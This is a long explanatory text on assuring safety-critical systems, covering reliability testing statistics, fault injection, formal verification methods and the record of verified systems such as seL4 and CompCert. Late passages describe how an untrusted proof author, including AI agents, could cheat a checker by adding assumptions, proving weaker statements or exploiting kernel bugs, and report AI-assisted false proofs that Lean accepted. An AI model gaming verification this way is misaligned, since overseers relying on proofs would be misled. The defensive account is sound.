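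The spacecraft project took a learned controller from simulation to a test in orbit. Its network had learned by trial and error to turn a satellite. This was a fairly safe first task, because a mistake may point the solar panels or antenna the wrong way but is unlikely to cause a collision. The engineers first connected the flight processor to a simulator, then added real sensors and motors. In orbit, one monitor checks the network's internal activity for signs of declining performance, and another enforces fixed safety limits. The hardware tests had not yet included faulty sensors, which could make the network and its monitors err at the same time.

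## How much testing can show

Tests like those of the satellite's controller can reveal mistakes, but engineers building a system that must almost never fail also need to know what they can conclude when every test passes.

### Hours without a failure

Suppose a system runs for t hours without failing. Under the exponential model, the probability of this is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. If λ were 3/t, the probability would be e^(−3), or about 5%, and a higher rate would make it lower still. Engineers therefore claim with 95% confidence that

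λ < 3/t.

A thousand hours without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, of fewer than three failures per thousand hours. For 99% confidence, the three becomes 4.6, because e^(−4.6) is about 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running day and night. If one unit fails during the test, the total rises to 4.7 billion hours.

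*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of confidence describes how severely the test challenges a bad system. It is easy to misread as the probability that the system is good. If every system that came up for testing were slightly too unreliable, one in twenty would still pass.

ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, uses the same formula for how far test cars must drive. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the distance as −ln(α) divided by the target rate, where α is the accepted chance of passing a car that misses the target. With α at 5%, this is again about 3 divided by the rate. The paper adds that the test routes must sufficiently cover the hazardous situations the car could meet, including unknown ones.

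### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if the test conditions match those of later use, the system does not change, and somebody notices every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, not merely similar. For example, some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into a maintenance mode. Records of ordinary use won't contain that combination. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the program will fail there, even though the old and new inputs differ only in this respect.

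The tests must also be independent of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches the odd result that, when tests might be correlated, further successes can eventually reduce the confidence a cautious assessor can justify. After enough tests, even an acceptable system should have failed at least once. If it hasn't, the assessor may start to suspect that failures come in clusters and that conditions have been easy so far.

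### A million years of testing

In 1993 Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a flight control system fail even once. Their target was one failure per billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours.

| Units on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
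| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are expensive, and a project can rarely afford to test more than ten of them. Testers also learn little about the failure rate from a single failure. To tell a good system from one ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good one and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one, they would have to wait for three failures. With 10,000 units, this would take about 342 years.

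Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year by a different route. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a system beforehand and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. Averaging over all these rates, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a system has run for a thousand hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a thousand more without failing is one half. An assessor needs to see about a billion failure-free hours before the chance of a failure in the next hour falls to one in a billion.

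### Extrapolating from bugs already removed

Programs usually improve during testing because programmers fix the bugs they find. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. In theory, this could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, since the failures of earlier versions also count as evidence.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.077% after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix reduced the failure rate about fourfold, so the program would reach their target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that, at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear,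 even if the curve stays accurate far beyond the data.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why testing has diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system, increasing the testing time nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A program with a hundred such faults, running on a thousand machines, would still fail about 20 times a year in total.

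The last fix may also introduce a new fault, and the program's earlier history puts no limit on how bad that fault could be. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the corrected program as new and restart the count of failure-free hours from zero. Zhao and colleagues likewise reject safety claims that extrapolate the falling rate at which human drivers have to take over from self-driving cars, although they consider such forecasts useful for planning.

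### A century without a coincidence

If separately written programs failed independently, testing would not have to take so long. Testers could measure each program's failure rate, which is much higher than the group's, and multiply the rates to estimate the group's. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programs that failed fairly often did not fail independently, but it did not show whether much better programs might.

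Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't settle whether programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together once in ten billion hours. Suppose the pair actually fails together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. In a century of testing, each program would fail about nine times, but the chance of seeing no joint failure would be about 92%. The testers would probably conclude that the programs were independent, and their estimate of the failure rate for a group of three would be hundreds of times too low.

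An experiment can show that programs do not fail independently, but it cannot confirm that their failures are independent enough for an aircraft. Any more elaborate model of joint failures has the same problem, because someone would have to check it at the low failure rates an aircraft requires.

### Slow systems and small programs

Some systems can nevertheless be tested thoroughly. A system that handles fewer inputs an hour needs fewer tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's target takes about 32 years for a system with one input an hour, 16 months for one input a day and 16 days for one input a month. They don't find this very encouraging. Flight controls read their inputs at least ten times a second, slower systems usually need longer for each input, and somebody or something has to check every answer.

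Reactor protection is a better candidate, because it seldom has to act and its targets are lower. Engineers need about 46,000 tests without a failure to claim with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Engineers ran tests of this kind on Sizewell B's main protection software after the regulator had licensed it. Before that, experts had to rely on other evidence, including intensive tests that did not represent real use. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000, but not the one in 10,000 originally required. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough.

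Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure software reliability wherever they can, because guessing can lead them to work on the wrong part of a system. In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part can cause a failure by itself. The mechanical part fails with probability 1/100 and the third part with 1/100,000. Analysts often give the program an absurdly low failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the third part look like the only problem. If the evidence supports only 1/100 for the program, the program and its backup will fail together ten times as often as the third part fails.

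Ashmore's test equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a computer with 32 cores can run 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes, enough to claim with 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one input in a million. It could try every possible input of a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values, about 134 million combinations, in four hours. A run-time monitor may be simple enough for testers to try every input that should trigger it. Ashmore concedes that this won't work for all software. A program that runs continuously would need 4.61 million hours of testing to support a claim of no more than one failure in a million hours, and testing can't correct a mistaken requirement.

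### Starting from earlier evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, and she can use Bayes' rule to take that knowledge into account. Suppose she wants to be 95% confident that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours. The zero-failure bound requires 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. But suppose the controller's design and verification already make her 90% confident that failures are too rare for any test to produce one. In the worst case, the remaining 10% probability is all on a failure rate just above the limit, because testing would quickly expose a much higher rate.

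After 7,500 hours, a good controller would almost certainly still be running without a failure. A bad one would have a chance of e^(−0.75), or 0.47. Her confidence is now

0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.47) = 0.95.

She has reached her goal in a quarter of the time. But with the same starting confidence and a target of one failure in a billion hours, she would still need 750 million hours of testing. If she had been 95% confident at the start, she would have needed no test. When the target failure rate is very low, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the initial judgement. Zhao and colleagues, who developed this cautious form of Bayesian reasoning for self-driving cars, suggest basing that judgement on the record of similar systems verified in a similar way.

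One failure can undo much of the confidence gained from testing. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a car's safety monitor that makes one mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. Under their assumptions, an assessor who distinguishes missed dangers from false alarms needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the calculation gives about a thousandth of that number, which is dangerously optimistic.

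Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use similar reasoning to explain how regulators can approve airliners after perhaps a thousand test flights. Let p be the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and q the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have one. The chance of n flights without a failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

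The second term shrinks as flights accumulate, but the first does not. If p is 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the software never fails during the life of the fleet. For the other 1%, the regulator needs assurance only about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, and so on.

Rushby and colleagues proposed to check whether certifiers accept this account and whether past software supports values of p that high. Even if past software does, the method relies partly on early service to expose a faulty design. That is much less reassuring for the machines Drexler had in mind, because even one serious accident would be unacceptable.

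Records of past use raise similar problems. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than the formula requires. But an operating system's behaviour can depend on the whole sequence of events since it started, including their timing. Such sequences almost never recur, so the client can't show that future sequences will come from the same distribution as the logged ones.

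Evidence from one setting can help a little in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with self-driving cars in which 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting justify 84% confidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 90%, where it levels off.

### Causing faults on purpose

Testers can use *fault injection* to cause hardware faults that rarely occur on their own. They flip bits in memory, cut a power supply or replace sensor readings with false ones, then check whether the system tolerates the fault. The heavy-ion experiments that split the TTP/C network used this method.

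Fault injection is a practical way to estimate a system's coverage of failures. If a system handled about 150 injected faults without a miss, testers could be 95% confident that its coverage was at least 98%, the level a standby pair needed to match three voting computers. The same confidence would take 1.2 million faults for the four computers that needed no more than one failure in 400,000 to fall outside their designers' assumptions. Both figures apply only if the injected faults occur in the same proportions as real ones, and testers can't inject a kind of fault they haven't thought of.

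Random inputs can reveal software faults that no tester thought to look for. If the inputs follow the pattern of real use, testers can also use the results to estimate the failure rate, but this is slow when failures are rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes DISE, a method that combines random tests with symbolic reasoning, which analyses whole sets of inputs at once. DISE runs random tests only in the regions that symbolic reasoning can't resolve.

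Suppose the reasoning proves a program correct for 99% of the inputs it will receive. If about 30,000 random tests on the remaining 1% all succeed, we can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of those inputs, and therefore on fewer than one in a million overall. Random tests of the whole program would need three million successful runs to support the same claim.

Tests can also check the assumptions behind a proof. A proof that a car's monitor always brakes in time may assume a dry road, and one test in the rain is enough to show the problem. Ladkin and Littlewood tell of a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The program didn't need location data, and the developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

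## Proving that a design meets its specification

Tests cover only the inputs someone tries. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a model of a system meets its specification. One proof can cover every possible input. But a design can meet its specification and still do harm, like the level crossing whose barrier closed too late for express trains. Even a simple voter can be proved to meet its specification for every input and still do harm.

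### A voter for three 64-bit words

A voter is worth the effort because, as Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*, point out, one faulty voter can bring down the whole redundant system. Suppose that three computers each send a 64-bit word, and the voter decides each bit of its output by majority. For inputs a, b and c, the output is

m = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c).

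AND gives a 1 where both words have a 1, and OR gives a 1 where at least one of them does. The specification requires only that if two of the inputs equal v, the output is v.

The inputs contain 192 bits, so they have 2¹⁹² possible combinations, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 2 × 10⁴¹ years. The proof takes three lines. Suppose that a and b both equal v. Then

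m = (v AND v) OR (v AND c) OR (v AND c)

= v OR (v AND c)

= v.

The last step is valid because v AND c can have a 1 only where v has a 1. The formula treats the three inputs alike, so the same argument works whichever two agree. It also works for words of any length.

Now suppose the inputs are 001, 010 and 100. Each position has two 0s and one 1, so the voter outputs 000, which no computer sent. The proof is still correct, but the specification has no rule for three different inputs. If the words were altitudes, the voter would pass on a figure that no computer had calculated, without any warning.

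One remedy is a voter that compares whole words and signals an error when no two match, which Mitra and McCluskey describe in their patent *Word voter for redundant systems*. In their example, the correct word is 01, but two faulty computers send 10 and 11. A bitwise voter outputs 11, whereas their voter signals an error. By their formulas, a 64-bit version needs 386 simple logic gates plus 192 gates that test whether two bits are equal, compared with 320 gates for a bitwise voter.

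However, giving an answer is sometimes better than raising an alarm. In an example from Florida State University's lecture notes *N-Modular Redundancy*, one of three computers sends the correct word, 0110, and the other two each get one bit wrong, sending 1110 and 0111. No two words match, so a voter that compares whole words raises an alarm, but a voter that takes the majority of each bit gets 0110, which is correct. Engineers who expect isolated flipped bits and have no safe state may prefer the bitwise voter, while those who can stop safely may prefer the alarm. They have to choose before anyone can prove anything about the voter.

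Sensor readings rarely match exactly, which makes the specification harder to write. Suppose a working altimeter is accurate to within 100 feet, and one altimeter reads 30,300 feet while two others read 30,100. If the true altitude is 30,200 feet, all three are working. If it is 30,000, the highest reading is off by 300 feet and that altimeter is faulty. The voter receives the same readings in both cases, so no program can determine from them whether the altimeter is faulty.

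AP, Babu and John (2025), in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*, used this argument to find the strongest specification that a voter for aircraft and rocket sensors could meet. When enough sensors are working, the voter must reject any reading that is wrong by more than three times the tolerance and accept any reading within the tolerance. It may accept or reject readings in between. They proved that their program meets this specification, assuming that no more than a stated number of sensors go wrong at once and that none has a Byzantine fault.

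### Exploring every state

The bitwise voter has no memory, so its output depends only on its current inputs. When several computers work together, the order of events matters too. Suppose a main computer and a spare must never control an aircraft at the same time. Each checks that the other is not in control, then takes control itself.

*Model checking* examines such a protocol by exploring every state it can reach. The engineer supplies a model, with a starting state and the possible steps, and a property that should always hold. The program finds every state one step from the start, then every new state one step from those, and so on until no new states appear. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, traces the method to papers published independently in 1981 by Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France.

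In this protocol each computer can be off, cleared to take control after its check, or in control, which makes nine combinations. The search reaches all nine, including the forbidden one in which both are in control. The program then prints the steps that led there, called a *counterexample*:

| Step | Main computer | Spare |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off |
| Main checks the spare | Cleared | Off |
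| Spare checks the main | Cleared | Cleared |
| Main takes control | In control | Cleared |
| Spare takes control | In control | In control |

Both computers checked before either had taken control. A test would reveal this mistake only if the two checks happened to be close together. Searching outwards from the start also finds the shortest counterexample, and *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (2016) recommends using the shortest one because it is the easiest to understand.

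The engineer might correct the protocol by having each computer raise a flag first and take control only if the other's flag is down. The search now reaches eight states, none of them the forbidden one, so the protocol has the *safety property* the engineer wanted, which requires that a particular bad thing never happens. But in one of those states both flags are up, and each computer waits forever for the other. The protocol therefore lacks a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens, in this case that a computer takes control after a flag goes up.

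Both kinds of property are necessary, since two computers that never took control would satisfy the safety property. A system breaks a safety property at a definite moment, so a finite list of steps can show the failure. It breaks a liveness property only by running forever without the good event, usually because it gets stuck or loops. No finite test can show this, because the event might still come later. When a system has deadlines, engineers therefore often replace "eventually" with a limit such as "within 50 milliseconds". This turns the requirement into a safety property, because the system breaks it the moment it misses the deadline.

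The spare could end the deadlock by lowering its flag whenever both flags are up and keeping it down until the main computer lowers its own. This version has both properties, as long as each computer eventually takes its next step. But if the main computer breaks down with its flag up, the spare never takes over, even though that is what a spare is for. The search won't find this problem unless the engineer includes breakdowns in the model. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Optimization* (2017) warns that an incorrect model or an inadequate specification can produce false results.

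Model checking suits communication protocols and control logic, where the mistakes are often in the order of events. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that, because model checking is exhaustive, it works only for systems with a finite number of states, and that number grows quickly as a system gets larger. An engineer can instead use *bounded* model checking, described in *Counterexample Guided Inductive Optimization Applied to Mobile Robots Path Planning* (2017), which looks for errors within a fixed number of steps and proves nothing about later ones. A bound of three steps would have missed the conflict in the table, which takes four steps to occur.

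### Proving a loop correct

*Deductive proof* can handle an unlimited number of states. The engineer states a *precondition*, which must be true when the program starts, and a *postcondition*, which must be true when it finishes. Loops are the difficult part because the number of passes may not be known in advance. For each loop, the engineer supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after every pass.

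Boyer and Moore (1981), in *MJRTY*, proved such a loop correct for voting in redundant systems. It finds the majority among any number of votes, but stores only one candidate and a count, k, which starts at 0. For each vote, the loop follows one of three rules:

1. If k is 0, the vote becomes the candidate and k becomes 1.
2. If k is above 0 and the vote matches the candidate, k goes up by 1.
3. If k is above 0 and the vote does not match, k goes down by 1.

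With the votes A, B, A, C, A, the count goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and A is the final candidate. The precondition is that there is at least one vote. The postcondition is that if any value has more than half the votes, it is the candidate. For the invariant, Boyer and Moore noticed that the votes read so far always divide into k votes for the candidate and a set of pairs in which the two votes disagree. The proof has three parts:

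- **Before the first pass**, there are no votes and k is 0, so the invariant is true.
- **Each pass keeps it true.** If k is 0, all earlier votes are in pairs, and the new vote starts a group for the new candidate. If the new vote matches the candidate, it joins the candidate's group. If it doesn't match, it forms a pair with one member of that group.
- **After the last pass**, any other value has no votes in the candidate's group and at most one in each pair. It therefore has at most half of all the votes, which is not a majority.

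The proof must also show that the loop ends. The usual way is to find a quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever, such as the number of unread votes.

The postcondition has a gap like the one in the bitwise voter's specification, because it doesn't restrict the result when there is no majority. With the votes A, A, A, B, B, B, C, the final candidate is C, which has one vote out of seven. Boyer and Moore therefore added a second loop to count the candidate's votes. They noted that a flight computer could omit this loop if its processors failed so rarely that a majority was certain enough.

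The argument above covers only the algorithm, and the program that implements it can still contain mistakes. Boyer and Moore's software took their Fortran program, with its specification and invariants, and generated 61 *verification conditions*, which are formulas that together imply the program is correct. Most concerned details that the argument ignores, such as reading past the end of the list of votes and overflow, the error that destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket. The loop's counter can reach one more than the number of votes, so that value must also fit in the computer's number format.

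The work took about 20 hours, much of it spent correcting wrong invariants and finding intermediate results that the theorem prover needed. Failure to prove a condition doesn't show whether the program is wrong, the invariant is too weak, or the prover missed an argument. Boyer and Moore's prover, for instance, could not finish one proof until they prompted it to consider separately the cases where a value was and was not the candidate.

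Deductive proof is therefore best for small, critical programs that must work on inputs of any size. It combines well with model checking. *Efficient majority vote algorithm*, an example in the system-description language TLA+, includes a model for checking the voting loop on all short sequences drawn from three possible values, and a proof for sequences of every length. The quick check can catch an obvious mistake before anyone spends days on the proof.

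### Letting a solver do the logic

Much of this work is routine logic that a program can do. An *automatic solver* looks for values that make a formula true. To prove the bitwise voter correct, an engineer asks for words a, b and c such that a equals b but the output differs from them. Any such words are a counterexample, and if the solver establishes that there are none, the property holds. The solver doesn't have to try all 2¹⁹² combinations, because it can rule out enormous groups of them by deduction.

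Solvers can also find gaps in a specification. If the engineer asks for three inputs that all differ from the voter's output, the solver could return 001, 010 and 100, each padded with zeros to 64 bits. Five minutes with a solver might therefore have revealed the voter's weakness before anyone relied on the proof.

The simplest solvers, *SAT solvers*, deal only with true and false. *SMT solvers* can also reason about numbers, lists and other kinds of data. In some programming languages, including Dafny, F* and Verus, the programmer writes specifications and invariants next to the code, and an SMT solver tries to prove the resulting conditions (Yao, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*). Filliâtre repeated the 1981 proof this way in *Boyer and Moore's MJRTY algorithm (1980)*. The solver Z3 proved his version without intermediate results from him, though he still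 had to write the invariants.

A solver can also run out of time before reaching an answer. Solvers work best on circuits and on conditions with fairly simple arithmetic, and are less dependable when a proof needs a new idea.

### Using ranges instead of exact values

*Abstract interpretation*, which the French computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, requires less from the engineer. In its simplest form, she supplies the program and the range of each input, and the analyser calculates a range for every variable. This range is certain to include all the variable's possible values, but it may include impossible ones too.

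Suppose an aircraft has 10 tonnes of fuel in two tanks, x tonnes in one and 10 − x in the other, and a program divides by the total. Each tank holds between 0 and 10 tonnes, so the analyser adds the two ranges and gets a total between 0 and 20 tonnes. That range includes zero, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, because the total is always 10. An analyser that tracked how the two quantities are related would avoid the false alarm but need more computing time.

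Somebody therefore has to examine every alarm. If there are no alarms, the program has none of the errors the analyser looks for, provided that the input ranges are right. An analyser given Ariane 5's true range of horizontal speeds would have raised an alarm at the conversion to 16 bits, but one given Ariane 4's range might not have.

Abstract interpretation is well suited to checking large programs for errors that no program should contain, such as overflow or division by zero. It is much less useful for checking that a program does its particular job, because it doesn't require the engineer to specify that job.

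### From an abstract design to code

A proof about a simplified model applies to the code only if the code corresponds to the model. One way to show that it does is to prove *refinement*, meaning that the code can do only what the model allows.

An abstract design for the aircraft's two computers might have three states, in which the main computer, the spare or neither is in control. A computer may take control when neither has it, and may later give it up. The engineer matches every state of the detailed protocol to one of these three. A solver or theorem prover then checks that each detailed step either matches a permitted abstract step or leaves the abstract state unchanged.

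Raising a flag leaves the abstract state unchanged, so that step passes. The last step in the table of the original protocol fails because the spare takes control while the main computer still has it, so the engineer can see exactly where the protocol departs from the design. Liveness needs a separate proof, because two computers stuck with both flags up never take a forbidden step.

Refinement is worth the effort when a project has a design it can rely on and must be sure that the code follows it. A project can repeat the process at several levels, from a design down to a program, its machine instructions and even the circuits. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes such a chain, ending in the layout of a computer chip. The theorem prover Lean checks the link from the specification to the parts of the design that the project generated from proofs. For later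 links, SAT solvers check that successive descriptions of the circuit are equivalent, because Hickey found no general tool for translating the usual hardware language into Lean.

### Accepting a proof from a source nobody trusts

Checking a proof that spells out every step doesn't take great ingenuity, even if finding it did. A *proof checker* needs only a short list of logical rules, and it rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from them, whether the author was careful, careless or dishonest. Boyer and Moore similarly pointed out in 1981 that the people who suggested intermediate results to their system did not have to be trustworthy, because the system proved every suggestion itself.

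However, users of their system still had to trust the whole theorem prover. Lean and Rocq (the prover that AP and colleagues used) separate searching for a proof from checking it. The search can use any method, including guesswork, but the result must pass a small checker called the *kernel*. An error elsewhere in the software may prevent it from finding a proof, but can't make the kernel accept a false one. Keeping the kernel small makes it easier to inspect, which matters because it is part of the *trusted base*, everything that a proof assumes but doesn't prove.

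Machine checking can also reveal mistakes in experts' proofs. *A verified model of fault-tolerance* reports that formalising an earlier proof about majority voting exposed an omission and led to a stronger theorem.

Proof checkers have become more important now that AI systems can write proofs. Yao gave GPT-5.4 423 specifications in Lean, and it produced acceptable programs and proofs for 95.0% of them, with up to 50 model calls for each. Because a proof checker can verify these proofs, nobody has to decide whether GPT-5.4 is reliable before accepting them. But the specifications were already written, so the result doesn't show that the model could have written good ones.

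Hickey used this method throughout his project, in which he directed a group of AI agents for five weeks and reviewed none of the proofs himself. He reports that Lean accepted no incorrect proofs. During two of those weeks, however, the project's error log reached number 256. The errors included claims that were too broad and mistakes in the statements the agents were trying to prove. This is one specialist's account of his own work, but it suggests that people still need to check the claims and the statements being proved, even when a machine checks all the proofs.

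An untrusted author can exploit the same weakness on purpose. The author could add a convenient assumption, so Hickey's project checks that each theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The author could also exploit a bug in the kernel, which a second checker written by different programmers may catch. The simplest way to cheat is to prove a weaker statement than the reader expects. To make this harder, Hickey's agents also write a short restatement of each result in plainer terms, and Lean checks that it follows from the original. A reader who understands the restatement may underestimate what the agents proved but can't overestimate it. Even so, Lean would accept the three-line proof about the bitwise voter, and a person would still have to notice that it doesn't cover the case where all three words differ.

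## What verified systems have achieved and what proofs leave out

A few teams have proved whole operating-system kernels, compilers and processor units correct. The track records of these systems show how much proof adds to testing and where defects remain.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. A bug in it can damage anything on the computer. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines.

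The group completed this refinement proof in 2009. Its first step shows that a detailed design follows the abstract specification, and its second shows that the C code follows the design. A later proof shows that the machine code does what the C code does, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that a correctly configured kernel stops one program from changing another's data without permission, blocking its access to resources or reading its secrets.

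Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to develop and the correctness proof took 20.5. About nine of the 20.5 went into general tools, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, nearly 50 for each line of code.

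Student projects and other early use had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the design, or places that programmers forgot to update when the design changed. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when there is no interrupt, but one line of code checked for zero instead.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. The project is describing its own product, but it also reports small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This suggests that people were looking for defects and that the verified code had fewer because of the proof.

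Changes to the kernel require changes to the proof. Klein and colleagues took a day to design and write a system call that combined several existing ones, and about a week to verify it. A larger set of features took several person-months to build and up to two person-years to verify.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested the seL4 kernel in a programme called HACMS, which began in 2012. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Early in the programme, a team of professional attackers could easily take control of it. Engineers then moved the software on its mission computer onto seL4 and put the camera software in a separate compartment. In 2015 the attackers started with access to that compartment and had six weeks to break out, but they failed. The camera software was still unverified and open to attack, but seL4 contained the damage.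 Six weeks of attacks can't show that a break-out is impossible, and the proofs covered only part of the helicopter's software.

### Compilers and processors

CompCert, a compiler by the computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues, translates C programs into machine code. Its main theorem is that the machine code behaves in a way the C program allows. Leroy reported in 2009 that developing it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq.

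Researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, a form of back-to-back testing. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, describes more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

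CompCert's wrong-code errors came from an unverified part, which prepared the C program for the verified part. The researchers also found a fault in CompCert's model of one processor. The model set no limit on a number that the processor stores in 16 bits, so the compiler sometimes produced one that was too large. Another tool rejected the result before it could do harm. After the developers fixed the early errors, Csmith found no more wrong-code errors in about six years of processor time, according to a passage that the seL4 paper quotes. Unlike all the other compilers, CompCert had no bugs in its middle stages.

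Hardware makers had a commercial reason to adopt proof. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly, because five entries were missing from a lookup table. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion would go wrong. At that rate, testers would need about 27 billion random divisions to have a 95% chance of seeing an error.

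Intel then began routinely using formal verification on its arithmetic circuits. For the Core i7, its engineers verified the whole unit that carries out the processor's basic operations and stopped using conventional coverage-driven tests for it. Kaivola and colleagues reported in 2009 that the verification took about 20 person-years. Arithmetic suits proof unusually well because everyone agrees on what division should do.

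### Where verified systems still fail

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) describes 16 bugs that Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, disk and operating system. One of these bugs meant that a duplicate message from the network could make Chapar's data inconsistent. Of the other five bugs, three were in specifications and two in verification tools.

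"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reported 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols, after months of searching. Unverified systems of the same kind do have protocol bugs, so the proofs achieved their purpose. But users depend on the whole system, and some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results.

Requirements can be wrong or missing even when the proof is sound. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security programs that AI agents wrote and verified. One program encoded data correctly for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. Another passed every proof despite a transposition in the code that derives encryption keys. In both cases, nobody had specified the property that failed.

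Some code always stays outside the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and 1,200 lines that start the kernel as code the proofs don't cover. In 2021 a user found a mistake in a function for another type of processor. The function was supposed to assemble an address from several pieces, but it started from zero and combined them with AND instead of OR, so the result was always zero. A proof would not have caught this, because the proofs assume that the hardware interface containing the function is correct.

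Hardware can violate a proof's assumptions. seL4's proofs assume that memory keeps its contents, but in some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in adjacent rows. In 2015, researchers at Google used this effect, called Rowhammer, to gain full control of a Linux computer. Even a system with proven software therefore needs redundancy against physical faults.

Timing can also reveal secrets. Two programs on one processor usually share a *cache*, a small fast memory for recently used data. If one program's data push the other's out, the second program can detect that its own reads have slowed and infer what the first was doing. The proof that seL4 keeps data confidential does not cover these timing leaks. In a 2014 study, *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues measured them on seL4 using 2,000 hours of observations and found that defences that had worked well on older processors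 were weaker on newer ones.

### False proofs that passed the checker

The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make its kernel accept a proof of anything, including a contradiction. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). An attacker could exploit that bug only by running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and anyone able to do that already had easier ways to cheat.

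The second bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers issued a fix within an hour of his report, according to the post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

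The false proof could also get past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug. However, according to Lean's release notes, Kumar demonstrated a single proof that exploited both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

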